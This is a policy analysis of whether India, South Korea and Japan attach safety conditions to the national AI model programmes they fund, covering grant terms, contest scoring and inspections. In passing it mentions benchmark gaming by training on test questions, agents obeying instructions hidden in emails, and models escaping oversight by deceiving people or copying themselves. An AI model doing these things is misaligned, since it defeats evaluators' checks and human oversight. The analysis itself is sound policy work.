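The government did set several precise terms for its support. A winning team had to incorporate as a company within 30 days of selection unless it already was one. IndiaAI would pay in stages as the team met its milestones, through grants, GPU credits or both. Developers could keep the intellectual property in their models, but the government would get a perpetual licence to use the models for public purposes. Outlook Business reported in *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission* that Singh told applicants developers would earn money from the models while the government kept full autonomy to use them for the public good.

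IndiaAI could have written safety terms into the same agreements. A milestone might, for example, require Gnani to show that its speech model refuses to imitate a named politician before the company receives its next batch of GPU credits. The licence might also let a ministry test a model without the developer's permission before using it in a public service. But the call requires no such test, and a ministry that found a fault would need another term to make the developer fix it.

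The call also allowed IndiaAI to take equity in a company later, if the company agreed. In February 2026 the government told parliament that it had approved 177.08 crore rupees for Soket, including 162.47 crore for computing. According to Mint, the government's later investment in Soket will convert into shares at a discount to the price of the next funding round. The government also plans to take 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam through convertible instruments linked to subsidised computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission Support*.

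A stake of that size gives the government little control over a company's safety decisions, although the investment agreement could include conditions that the call does not mention. The government would also have a financial interest in the company's growth, which might make it less willing to delay a release over a safety concern. But a shareholder usually gets regular information about the company, which a grant officer might have to request.

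In November 2026 the ministry had to decide whether Sarvam, a funded developer, had broken the terms of its support. Sarvam had launched Token Factory, which sells access to other companies' models, including the Chinese models DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. Critics objected to a state-backed company selling access to the Chinese models. According to *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission* (Aryan, 2026), Krishnan replied for the ministry that hosting open models did not violate the mission's principles or misuse its incentives.

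Krishnan's defence was partly about security. He told NDTV that the government itself used open models because running them in India kept data from leaving the country. Running them locally protects users' data, but it does not show whether the models refuse dangerous requests, which neither he nor the critics discussed. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, argues that a company with public support must remain accountable for the technology it promised to develop. It too defines accountability by what the company builds, and its main criticism is that India backs selected companies without building an industry around them.

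The government may soon change its funding terms. So far it has subsidised GPUs for training, but Krishnan said it wants to extend support to inference, the running of a finished model for users. Startups would not have to reapply, but the ministry would need to design a new scheme. Krishnan did not mention a safety condition, though inference support would be a natural place to add one, because the state would be helping to pay each time a model answered a member of the public.

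### The Safe and Trusted AI projects

India funds safety work through a separate part of the mission, Safe and Trusted AI, which was already one of its seven pillars when the call opened. MeitY's *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025), an answer to the upper house of parliament eight days after the call, describes the pillar's work as responsible AI projects, Indian tools and frameworks, self-assessment checklists for innovators, and guidelines.

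The strand's budget is 20.46 crore rupees, about 0.2 per cent of the mission's 10,371.92 crore. The pillar that pays for foundation models has 1,971.37 crore, roughly 96 times as much. This ratio alone does not show neglect, because research on safety tools costs far less than training large models. But the small budget does limit how much testing the strand could do for 20 funded models if the government ever asked it to.

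The strand now has 13 projects, and the ministry's answer names the eight that it chose first:

- IIT Jodhpur is studying machine unlearning in generative foundation models, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model.
- IIT Roorkee is designing synthetic data that reduces bias in datasets.
- The National Institute of Technology Raipur is working on bias in healthcare systems.
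- DIAT Pune and the company Mindgraph are developing explainable, privacy-preserving AI for security.
- IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad and the Telecommunication Engineering Center, a government technical body, are working on privacy-preserving machine learning.
- IIIT Delhi and the same centre are building tools to assess the fairness of AI models.
- Civic Data Labs is building ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit that lets the people an algorithm affects take part in auditing it.
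- Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham and the Telecommunication Engineering Center are developing Track-LLM, a framework for testing the transparency and risks of large language models.

Most of these projects deal with bias, privacy or explanation, as the call does. Track-LLM would be the easiest to apply to the funded models, because it is meant for large language models and covers risk assessment. IIT Jodhpur's work could help a developer that trained on personal data and later had to remove it under the DPDP Act.

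Neither the call nor the ministry's answer requires funded developers to use any of these tools. The pillar offers innovators checklists to assess themselves, which suggests voluntary use. A practical reason not to make the tools compulsory in January 2025 was that the researchers were still building them. But the call could have required winners to join trials of the tools as they became ready, and the government selected its second cohort seven months after naming the eight projects.

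In July 2025 the government still described the projects and the safety institute as work to coordinate responsible AI, and discussed them separately from the models and computing it was funding, according to Lokmat Times. A developer could complete every milestone without contacting the mission's responsible AI researchers.

### The Principal Scientific Adviser's white paper

Jain and Thakur's white paper is the most detailed government account of how India might govern the models it is paying for. It is undated but covers the launches at the AI Impact Summit of February 2026. Jain and Thakur present it as an explanatory document and say its views are not the office's formal policy.

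Their starting point supports early safety checks. They argue that a developer's decisions in designing and training a foundation model affect the performance and risks of every product built on it, and that the model's biases can spread to those products too. So, they say, responsibility cannot rest only with the company that builds the final application. For example, if Sarvam's model treated some Hindi dialects as less educated, a welfare office and a bank that used it could both inherit the fault, and neither would be well placed to retrain the model.

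For remedies, the paper looks to rules and standards that already exist or that the government is developing. The 2025 governance guidelines, which are not legally binding, recommend transparency reports that could include red-teaming results, impact assessments and the steps a developer took to reduce risks. They also recommend that a company's duties depend on its role and the level of risk. The DPDP Act requires developers that process personal data to have a lawful purpose and reasonable security. These measures could be written into grant conditions, but the paper does not propose making transparency reports a condition of GPU support.

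The paper focuses most on benchmarks. Jain and Thakur argue that without them regulators cannot compare models properly or set thresholds for acceptable performance. They describe Indic-Bias, which tests models for stereotypes about 85 Indian identity groups, and SangrahaTox, which tests the safety of models that handle images and text. Indic-Bias's developers have run it on 14 popular models, and a funder that wanted a minimum standard on bias could use it now. Most of the other benchmarks they list measure ability in Indian languages, such as translation, speech recognition or exam knowledge. The paper offers no benchmark that tests whether models help with cyberattacks or weapons.

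The paper suggests that standard benchmarks could help the government decide which models qualify for public purchase. It does not suggest using them to select developers or to release the next instalment of a grant. Using them for those decisions would cover models that the government never buys, including open-weight ones.

The paper also shows that the government already sets detailed security requirements for the private cloud providers that take part. They must meet standards on data location, legal compliance, security and service levels, which the government enforces through audits and procurement conditions. They must also follow the national cybersecurity agency's rules on keeping logs and handling incidents. By contrast, in its call, the government asked developers training models on these providers' GPUs for a commitment to security and ethical guidelines.

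## South Korea's contest rules and scores

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT evaluates the models it funds about every six months and drops the weakest team. Safety accounts for only a few of the points. In the first evaluation it was one of five subjects in a test worth 10 of the 100 points. In the second it was one of seven subjects in a test worth 15 points, and the scores show that this test could not have decided which team was eliminated. The ministry was much stricter about originality. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud's team, which had one of the four best scores, because parts of its model used weights that another company had trained.

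### What the 2025 call asked

Fifteen consortia applied in 2025. The ministry reviewed their documents, heard presentations from ten and chose five, according to Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, UpStage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research*. Those five companies led the winning teams, while well-known companies such as Kakao and KT were not selected. The winners shared about 200 billion won of support, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*. The support included GPUs and training data, with broadcast video worth 20 billion won.

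Press coverage quotes only one clause of the application guidelines, which lets the government adjust or suspend support when its budget is short. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026), the ministry said that the guidelines used wording and examples to explain what counted as an independent model, and that it also explained this at information sessions. Neither account mentions a safety plan, test or report. The guidelines or the agreements that the five teams signed may still require one, so the coverage does not show whether the call had a safety requirement.

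The ministry's reasons for choosing the five teams do not mention safety either. The ministry praised the teams' ability to develop advanced models, their plans to build them from scratch and to move beyond text to images and sound, and their open-source policies, which would let other companies use the models commercially. Those companies' products would inherit any fault in the models, so the open-source policies were a good reason to ask about safety at this stage.

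The ministry planned to evaluate the teams every six months, drop one each time and finish with two by the first half of 2027. It would consider each team's technology, likely effect on industry and plans for growth abroad, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to conduct 1st evaluation of national AI foundation model project*. The first evaluation slipped from December 2025 to January 2026 because some teams could not get their GPUs to run at full performance. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, which were also competing, had supplied those GPUs.

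The ministry increased its computing support from about 500 Nvidia B200 chips in the second half of 2025 to 768 in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second half, according to Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation*. A ministry official estimated that renting the latest batch for six months would cost about 40 billion won per team, according to 안's *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* (2026). The ministry has strong leverage to enforce any requirement because a team that loses its place loses this computing support at once.

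### The originality rule

According to ZDNet Korea (2026), the ministry defines an independent model as one whose developer itself carried out the whole process of designing the architecture, preparing the data, initialising the weights and training the model. Initialising the weights means giving them fresh starting values, so that nothing carries over from earlier training. A fine-tuned foreign model does not count as independent.

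The ministry applied this definition to components as well as whole models. According to Digital Today, it refused to recognise a model that used an outside company's encoder in a "frozen" state. An encoder is the part of a model that turns pictures or sound into numbers that the language model can process. A developer freezes an encoder by leaving its weights unchanged while training the rest of the model.

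The ministry said it judged originality from technical, policy and ethical perspectives, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. The policy and ethical tests covered freedom from outside licensing limits, transparency and respect for open-source licences. They did not cover the model's behaviour towards users, so a model that insults people or explains how to make a weapon could pass the ethical test.

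Naver Cloud's model used video and audio encoders from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba, without resetting their weights. Naver's technical report mentioned the encoders. Ten outside specialists read the teams' technical reports and training logs to check how each team had developed its model. Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung said that a team using an open model should have completely reset the weights and rebuilt them with its own data, and should have been able to prove that it had done so.

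Naver's total score was among the top four, along with those of LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, so it would have stayed in the contest on points alone. The ministry had expected to drop only one team, but it eliminated both Naver and NC AI, the fifth team.

The originality rule is a real condition of support, because a team that fails it loses its GPUs however good its other marks are. The ministry was willing to remove one of the country's best-known technology companies over this rule alone, but the rule concerns where a model's weights came from, not whether the model is safe.

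### The dispute over Naver's encoders

Naver argued that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed ones were a minor part of the project. The ministry did not consider this defence because Naver submitted it after the evaluation had begun. Ryu also said that, as far as he knew, the company had not asked beforehand whether it could use the encoders. The ministry accepted that the encoders were open source and free of licensing problems, but still held that Naver had failed to design and train the model from scratch.

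Eliminated teams had ten days to object and could apply for the vacant place, but Naver accepted the decision and said it would not try to return. Two consortia applied, one led by Motif Technologies and the other by Trillion Labs, according to Digital Today's *Additional call for Dokpamoh project receives applications*. Motif won the place and developed its model from February to July 2026, while the other three teams had started in January.

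Other companies besides Naver had trouble with the boundary. After the five teams unveiled their models in December 2025, some faced accusations of plagiarism over open-source code and encoders. The ministry allows teams to use open-source tools but not finished weights, and developers found the distinction unclear. Ryu promised more specific guidance for the second round. Companies in the remaining teams complained to Digital Today that they had started work without it and did not know whether some of their partners' technology would pass. A ministry official replied that the minimum standard was already clear and that the details would come later.

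In the second evaluation, the expert panel checked the minimum standard again while it scored the teams. Ryu attributed Motif's later elimination to its marks for usability and applicability, and the ministry praised the company's achievements in developing its own model. It therefore does not seem that any team was eliminated over originality.

The ministry could write a safety rule in the same form. For example, it could require every model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of requests for malware, and drop a team that missed this mark even if it led in mathematics. Getting the evidence would be harder. Naver mentioned the encoders in its report, and training logs can show whether a team started from fresh weights. But a developer may not report a safety failure it never looked for, so someone outside the team would have to run the test.

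The Naver dispute also shows why the ministry should publish such a rule before the teams begin training. A developer that learns of a new standard just before an evaluation may not have time to retrain its model and will have reason to complain if it fails.

### Safety in the first evaluation

The ministry awarded up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for an expert review and 25 for a user evaluation. It published LG AI Research's scores and some averages but withheld most of the other teams' scores to avoid harming the companies.

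| Part of the first evaluation | Maximum | LG AI Research | Average of five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIA benchmark, including safety | 10 | 9.2 | Not published |
| Global benchmarks common to all teams | 20 | 14.4 | Not published |
| Benchmarks matched to each team's targets | 10 | 10.0 | Not published |
| Expert review | 35 | 31.6 | 28.5 |
| User evaluation | 25 | 25.0 | 20.8 |
| Total | 100 | 90.2 | 79.7 |

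The NIA benchmark, worth 10 of the 100 points, covered safety, mathematics, reasoning, long-text understanding and reliability. Safety was worth 2 points if the five fields counted equally, but the published figures include only the combined mark. SK Telecom and LG tied for the top mark of 9.2, so neither can have lost more than 0.8 points on safety.

NC AI's NIA mark is not public, so it is impossible to tell whether safety affected its elimination. Its total was below Naver's, but the figures do not show where it lost the points.

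The ministry had set aside 2.4 billion won in July 2025 to commission three of the NIA test sets, covering mathematics, knowledge of Korea and long-text comprehension, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Independent AI Models to Undergo Korean Evaluation* (2025). None of the three covered safety, so the safety questions used in January must have come from somewhere else. The published results do not show who wrote those questions or what they tested. They could have covered slurs, advice to someone in distress, help with cyberattacks or all of these, and a high mark would mean something different in each case.

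The ministry planned to publish the three commissioned sets so that other Korean developers could use them. This would help smaller companies test their models, but if safety questions were published too, a team could train its model to answer them correctly without making it safer in general.

The ministry also agreed with the teams on benchmarks matched to each team's targets, because a common test could not reflect what each consortium was trying to build. A team with a safety goal could perhaps have asked for a safety benchmark, but the published results do not name the benchmarks.

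### Safety in the second evaluation

The ministry kept the split of 40, 35 and 25 points for the second evaluation in August 2026 but changed the tests within it. The biggest change was a new 25-point benchmark, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AAII), which combines several performance tests that a private American company, Artificial Analysis, runs on models from around the world. The ministry also added a public vote worth 10 of the 25 user points.

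According to 서's *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (2026), the second evaluation raised the NIA benchmark from 10 points to 15 and widened it to seven fields: mathematics, knowledge, long-text comprehension, safety, reliability, Korean and instruction following. If the fields counted equally, safety was worth about 2.1 points, almost the same as before, because most of the extra five points went to the added fields.

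On 27 August the ministry published every team's scores. The totals in the table come from 최, 안 and 서 (2026), *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*. A few of the user scores, including both of Upstage's, come from subtraction using the published totals and averages.

| Part of the second evaluation (maximum) | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks (40) | 22.2 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 24.6 |
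| NIA benchmark alone (15) | 13.4 | 12.7 to 13.4 | 12.7 to 13.4 | 12.7 |
| Expert review (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Specialist users (15) | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Members of the public (10) | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total (100) | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

LG finished third and stayed in the contest, while Motif finished fourth and went out. The gap between them was 3.2 points.

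The NIA marks were much closer than that. The four teams averaged 13.05, and SK Telecom had the highest mark, 13.4. Even if three teams had scored 13.4, the fourth would have needed about 12.0 to produce that average, so the best and worst teams were at most about 1.4 points apart.

The actual spread was smaller still. Motif received the lowest mark, 12.7, according to *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (이승현, 2026), a column by an adjunct professor at Gachon University. That put Motif 0.7 points behind SK Telecom.

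Motif would have been eliminated even with a perfect NIA score. Full marks would have added 2.3 points and raised its total to 68.1, still 0.9 below LG's. The NIA safety test therefore could not have decided the result, whatever its share of the 15 points.

This does not show that the four models were equally safe. Safety has no separate published minimum, so one team might have offset a low safety score with a high one in mathematics, and the combined NIA mark would not show it.

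Without the 25 user points, LG would have come last with 50.1 points, behind SK Telecom on 51.5, Motif on 51.7 and Upstage on 51.8. Ryu said in August that the gaps were too small for any one part to count as decisive. He also said that the public vote had not changed the outcome. According to the table, he was right, since Motif would still have come last without it. But the specialist and public votes together put LG ahead of Motif.

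The 49 specialist users, all heads of AI startups, and 185 members of the public tried each model and rated it from 1 to 5. The ministry described this as a test of usability and of how useful the models felt in practice. A user who received an offensive answer might have given a lower score, but few people trying out a new assistant ask it for help with a crime, so the scores provide little evidence about dangerous capabilities.

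### Risk management in the expert review

Safety also came up in the expert review. Ten outside experts (three from industry, five from universities and two from research institutes) read each team's documents and questioned the team. The ministry dropped the highest and lowest marks and averaged the rest.

The experts could award 10 points for development strategy and technology, 10 for results and plans, and 15 for wider effects and contribution. None of these headings mentions safety. But according to OhmyNews, the experts gave LG good marks for its handling of AI risks, its plans to work with foreign partners, and its work on AI agents. They must have counted risk management under one of the three headings, though the ministry did not publish how many points it was worth.

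LG had the highest expert score, 29.5, but SK Telecom was only 0.2 points behind. Risk management is therefore unlikely to have counted heavily in LG's favour, unless LG lost points on other criteria. Motif was 2.4 points behind LG in this part and would still have been eliminated with LG's expert score.

OhmyNews also credited LG's model with strength in reliability and safety, mainly citing its ninth place worldwide on an Artificial Analysis measure of how well models avoid hallucination. Avoiding hallucination is useful in a model that a hospital or ministry might use, because a confident false answer can do harm. However, the ranking measures accuracy, and a model that rarely makes things up could still give a criminal accurate instructions.

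The expert review could become a better way to assess safety than a benchmark with fixed questions, because experts can ask a team what it did after finding a fault, who can stop a release, or why it tested in Korean but not in English. But ten people's judgements are hard for anyone else to check. 이승현 makes this criticism of the whole review, which he calls a thin sample for 35 points.

### Motif's objection

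Motif at first accepted its elimination but changed its mind nine days later, according to 유's *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은* (2026). It filed a formal objection and asked the ministry to publish the detailed scores, but ruled out returning for the third round. Lee (2026) reported in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that Motif's model, Motif 3, had the best benchmark result of the four but the lowest total score. The other teams agreed to the release of the scores, and the ministry published them that evening.

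Motif's main complaint was about how the ministry converted AAII scores into contest points. Motif 3 scored 47 on the index, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. After the conversion, only about 4 contest points separated first from last. Motif argued that this weakened the benchmark's ability to distinguish the teams.

The published marks suggest that the ministry gave a quarter of a contest point for each AAII point. Motif's score of 47.4 became 11.9, and SK Telecom's 35 became 8.8. At that rate, a 16-point gap on the index becomes a 4-point gap in the contest, as a weight of 25 out of 100 implies. Motif's real disagreement was therefore with the weight, which the teams had known in advance.

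The ministry said it had worked out the criteria with the teams over several meetings and that no team had objected to the final version. Kim Kyungman, who heads its AI policy office, defended the weight on usability. The ministry had raised the expert points for practical use from 10 to 15 and kept 25 points for users because the project exists to get Korean models into use, according to 서's *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용* (2026). Kim said the ministry would examine Motif's objection mainly for unfairness in procedure and form, and decide within 15 days. Only the other three teams were still in the contest in October, so Motif's elimination stood.

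이승현 mostly sides with the ministry. He argues that the AAII covers only English text, that its owner warns of its limits, and that no government should let a private foreign company's index decide who gets public money. But he faults the ministry's procedure, because it changed the criteria as the technology changed and explained this only afterwards, which looked arbitrary to the companies involved. He would still judge usability, but by how often a model succeeds at tasks that others can repeat rather than by impressions.

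His argument also applies to safety. If a safety score rested on ten experts' impressions, the losing team could make the same complaint and would find the score easier to overturn. The ministry could more easily defend a test that another laboratory could repeat.

### Training for the test

A second dispute concerned "benchmaxing", which means training a model to score well on a particular benchmark without improving it generally. An American data company, AfterQuery, approached several of the teams in July 2026 and offered data and methods that could raise their benchmark scores, according to 서's *'벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토* (2026). 이승현 reports that Motif had bought a dataset related to the AAII. Motif said it had done no special training to raise its score, and nobody has shown that it cheated.

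The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. The company said it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting (fitting a model so closely to its training examples that it does poorly on new ones), and the ministry left the allegation out of the scores. People in the industry doubted the check could have found much. Artificial Analysis sees only the answers a model returns over an internet connection, not the data used to train it.

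The same limits would apply to a safety benchmark. A team could train its model to refuse the exact requests in a known test, and the answers alone might not reveal this. The experts who checked originality could also read training logs, and the ministry could use those logs in a safety check, for example to see whether a team had trained on the test questions. It could also keep the questions secret and change them for each round.

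The ministry held back scores in both rounds, citing possible harm to companies, until it changed its mind after Motif's demand. Eliminated companies complained of a stigma even when their technology was good, and some saw their share prices fall sharply, according to Seoul Shinmun's *논란 이어진 '국대 AI' 판 바꾼다* (2026). A failed safety test would probably hurt a company more than a low usability mark, so the ministry might be even less willing to publish one. But it would also have more reason to publish it, because people may already be using the model.

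### The third evaluation

The ministry plans to hold the third evaluation around the middle of February 2027 and choose two of the three remaining teams, according to 조's *국가대표 AI '투트랙' 재편…프런티어 AI에 4.7조 출자 추진* (2026). The ministry had not yet settled the scoring in August, according to The Korea Times, and press accounts of its October briefing on the project include no scoring scheme. The ministry may have agreed on one with the teams without publishing it, since it consulted them on the criteria for the second evaluation.

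Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament in October that the third round should produce models close to the open-weight models that developers use worldwide. He had said in August that the ministry needed to rethink an evaluation method designed a year and a half earlier. Kim Kyungman said the focus of AI development had shifted to agents, difficult reasoning and coding during the second evaluation, and that the ministry would set a new target with the teams.

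Agents raise safety questions that chatbots do not. An agent that manages a company's files might delete the wrong folder or obey an instruction that a stranger has hidden in an email. The ministry could test for such failures while it measures how well the agents work. Officials have said they may add criteria for the third evaluation, but they have not mentioned safety as one of them.

Representatives of two teams told 서 that the ministry could alter the 40-35-25 split, and one wanted benchmarks to count for less. The NIA benchmark's safety questions are part of the benchmark score, so they might count for less too, unless the ministry protected their marks or moved safety to another part of the evaluation.

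*독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) collects proposals from academics and people in the industry. Most concern performance and usability, such as using several benchmarks instead of one and giving the teams concrete targets in advance. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University said that a Korean model should suit the country's factories, language, culture and security needs, which comes close to two of the meanings of safety. Park Seung-hee, an executive at a Korean company, proposed recording which version of a model the evaluators used and in what system, so that others could repeat the test.

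Park's proposal would be especially useful for safety. LG has already followed its second-round model with K-EXAONE 2.5 and aims to finish a more capable one by January 2027, according to 이's *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다* (2026). If the ministry recorded the version, a ministry or company that wanted to use the new model would know the model needed a new test.

Bae told parliament that the public sector would begin using the second round's results in earnest and that the government would spread them to industry and research, according to Newspim's *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속…프런티어 AI는 별도 추가"* (2026). The models passed an evaluation in which a team could make up for poor safety marks with good marks in other subjects, but a hospital or tax office might reasonably assume that a state-backed model had passed a safety check.

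The original plan gave each of the two finalists 1,000 GPUs, but that prize is now less certain. The ministry said in October that the amount and form of support might change, then said it would keep the planned GPU support, according to 세계일보's *'독파모' 산업특화 재편… 챗GPT 맞설 프런티어 모델 키운다*. It is also considering incentives for finalists that join the new frontier programme. Participating companies complained that they bear the risk when the policy changes. A safety rule added late could prompt the same complaint, though the ministry has told the teams from the start that its targets would change.

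The ministry has another chance to set a safety condition in the frontier programme. Bae said the government added the programme partly because the contest's models could not reach the level needed for cyber defence. He was referring to the alarm in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model found old software vulnerabilities by itself. A model good enough for cyber defence could also help attackers, so testing for dangerous capabilities would matter more in this programme than it has in the contest.

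The ministry plans to choose a lead developer by competitive tender after parliament approves the 2027 budget in December, and could name the winner as early as February, according to Reuters' *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model* (2026). The government intends to invest as a shareholder and to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. As of October, it had not settled the detailed terms, so it could still require developers to pass a safety test to enter the tender or to receive each batch of chips.

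## How the three governments check funded developers after selection

The rules and official statements published so far do not require funded developers in any of the three countries to prove, after selection, that their models are safe. The agreements developers sign could still include such a requirement. South Korea's ministry examines the models every six months, but safety makes up a small part of the score. India pays developers as they reach milestones, but its call for proposals does not list them. In Japan, NEDO checks what developers spend and then follows their commercial results for five years. The national safety institutes work separately from the funding. South Korea's institute has evaluated 42 models but has published results for only one, made by Kakao, an unsuccessful applicant to the national contest.

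### South Korea's half-yearly evaluations

The National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA) and the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a standards and testing body, jointly oversee the contest, according to the journalist Jie. The teams receive most of their support in kind. The government provides GPUs, buys training data for all the teams, helps each team prepare its own data, and lets the teams use the title "K-AI company", according to *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026), a note by the South Korean law firm Shin & Kim.

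The ministry therefore has no final bill to approve. It checks teams through the half-yearly evaluation. Because the government only lends the chips, it can end a team's support without reclaiming any money.

The ministry does not enforce every target it sets. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* (2026) reports that, by the government's account, the project's goal of 95 per cent of the best models' performance required a score above 57 on the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026. All four teams missed the target, with Motif scoring highest at 47, but the ministry still passed three of them because it ranks the teams against each other. If the ministry set a safety target, it might likewise keep the best teams even if all of them missed it. To prevent this, it would have to make the safety target pass/fail, like the originality rule.

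Six months is also a long time between checks on models already in use. Upstage has connected its model to the web portal Daum, and SK Telecom has applied its model in the defence sector. The ministry counted both as strengths in August. If Upstage's model began giving Daum's users dangerous medical advice in September, the next scheduled evaluation would be five months away. Neither Jie nor the law firm's note mentions a duty to report such a failure to NIPA before then, though the agreements may include one.

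### India's milestones

According to Sachdeva, IndiaAI's Project Management and Evaluation Committee checks proposals against service-level agreements, which set out what the parties promise to deliver, and approves each developer's allocation. For a large or complex request, it may also ask for a detailed project proposal and an itemised list of what the developer needs.

Under the call's staged payments, a developer might receive one share of its GPU time at the start and another after finishing a first model. Applicants had to propose their own milestones, so a safety milestone is most likely where a developer volunteered one or officials added one before signing.

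According to Outlook Business, the call also let developers combine this support with money from state governments, other ministries and other sources. A company with several funders could miss an IndiaAI milestone and continue with the others' money, so a safety condition would work better if all the public funders applied it.

Sarvam's model changed size between proposal and release. Before the award, Inc42's *Sarvam, Gnani Likely To Get Incentives For Building AI Models* reported that the company had pitched a 70-billion-parameter model that could handle more than text. The government then announced support for a 120-billion-parameter model, and Sarvam published models of 30 billion and 105 billion. It is unclear whether officials agreed to a new milestone or accepted the smaller models as meeting the old one. Flexibility about size makes sense in research, since a team may find that a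 smaller model works better, but a safety milestone would need a firmer minimum.

Inc42 also reported that Sarvam would probably get GPU time worth 200 crore rupees free, but Sarvam's co-founder has since described a 40 per cent discount. If he is right, and the ministry stopped the subsidy, a developer would have to pay the full price instead of 60 per cent of it, or stop training. This is a serious threat to a startup but less so to a company the size of Tech Mahindra.

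Sachdeva measures the programme's progress by launches, parameter counts and benchmark results. Three models had come out by February 2026, which Sachdeva counts as 15 per cent of the target of 20. Sarvam's larger model scored 90.6 on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. Sachdeva finds little public information on how people use the models or what results they produce, and proposes a public dashboard showing each developer's progress against its milestones. This dashboard would also show whether any milestone concerns safety.

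### NEDO's inspections in Japan

NEDO publishes more of its procedure than the South Korean and Indian governments do. In Cycle 3, it allowed about a month between choosing the developers and formally awarding the grants. It used that time to review each project's research plan and budget in detail and finalize them. Each project's chief researcher files the documents and checks the staff's daily work logs. Developers must also use NEDO's online project management system.

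Payment depends on two inspections, one during the project and one at the end. According to NEDO's outline of how its projects run, inspectors read invoices and other evidence, and the agency covers only the costs it accepts as necessary for the work. For example, if a startup claims 300 million yen for computing and NEDO covers two thirds, the subsidy would be 200 million yen. If the inspectors find that 30 million yen of the claim was spent on another product, the subsidy falls to 180 million yen. They do not need to run the model to decide this.

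NEDO can also review the research itself. Outside experts evaluate longer projects at mid-term, typically in the third year of five, but a GENIAC project lasts only about six months. For some projects, NEDO sets up a stage-gate committee, which decides partway through whether the work should continue. The Cycle 3 guidelines do not mention such a committee, but they let NEDO change or stop a project midway. This power is the closest GENIAC comes to a payment gate, and NEDO could use it for safety if it set a safety standard.

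After a project ends, outside experts judge whether the developer met its targets and how it will bring the model into use. NEDO then collects yearly reports on commercialisation and may ask a developer that profits from the work to pay back some or all of its grant. METI tracks similar results across the larger programme that includes GENIAC. It aims for at least 80 per cent of completed projects to meet their own targets and for at least half of the technologies to reach practical use about three years after each project ends. The provisional figure for the first goal in 2025 was exactly 80 per cent. A developer could help METI reach both goals with a model that no one had tested for safety.

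NEDO's rule on publicity comes closer to a check before release. Developers must tell NEDO before they announce results or products, normally a month ahead for a press release and two months ahead for a press conference. The two sides then agree on what the developer will publish. The rule is meant to coordinate publicity and ensure that developers credit the programme, but it also means NEDO should know about a major launch before the public does.

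A developer that misuses research money must return some or all of it, and NEDO can refuse the developer new contracts and grants for up to three years. NEDO normally bars the researchers responsible from applying for one to five years, or ten if they took the money for themselves. It also usually publishes the names of those involved, and it informs other public funders. NEDO can visit an institution to check how it manages research money, but the guidelines provide no similar visit to check how a developer tests its model.

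### Support that governments cut, delayed or questioned

The known disputes over support are mostly South Korean, and none of the reasons that officials gave was a safety failure.

| Case | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's first evaluation, due in December 2025 | The ministry postponed it to January 2026 | Some teams could not get their GPUs to run at full performance |
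| Naver Cloud, January 2026 | Lost its place in the contest | Used encoders that Alibaba had trained |
| NC AI, January 2026 | Lost its place | Lowest total score |
| Motif, August 2026 | Lost its place | Lowest total score, with weak marks for usability |
| Sarvam | Kept its support after public criticism | Hosting Chinese open models did not breach the mission's principles |

The five cases come from official documents and press coverage, not from national auditors' reports or the full parliamentary records of the three countries, which may contain more. The accounts of these cases mention no repayment. Japan has no entry in the table, but NEDO's rules would let the agency make corrections that never reached the press, such as refusing an invoice.

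The ministry has also changed its timetable to be fair to a team. When it announced the extra place in January 2026, a vice-minister said the team that filled it would get as much time as the others, even if that delayed the second evaluation past the end of June. Motif joined in February, and the ministry announced the results in August. It could presumably also adjust the timetable for a safety test.

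Ministers in India and South Korea have also answered parliamentary questions about the programmes, mostly on money, the number of models and future plans. An answer by India's IT ministry in February 2025 covered safety, but it listed research projects and did not mention tests of the models the state would fund.

### South Korea's safety institute

The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Vision & Mission* gives it three jobs: improving scientific understanding of AI safety, supporting Korean AI companies on safety, and developing safety policy. For the first, it classifies risks, builds test datasets and tools, and develops evaluation methods. The institute's *AI Safety Assessment* gives two examples of risks that call for national attention: a model that could help someone make or obtain chemical or biological weapons, and a model that could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people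 or copying itself without permission.

These examples are much closer to dangerous capabilities than anything the ministry has described in the contest's scoring, so the institute could fill a gap. But its published tasks don't include the power to demand a model from a developer. According to the Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Policy*, the institute advises companies on international evaluations, certification and foreign rules. Companies may be more open with an adviser than with an inspector, but they can also decline the advice.

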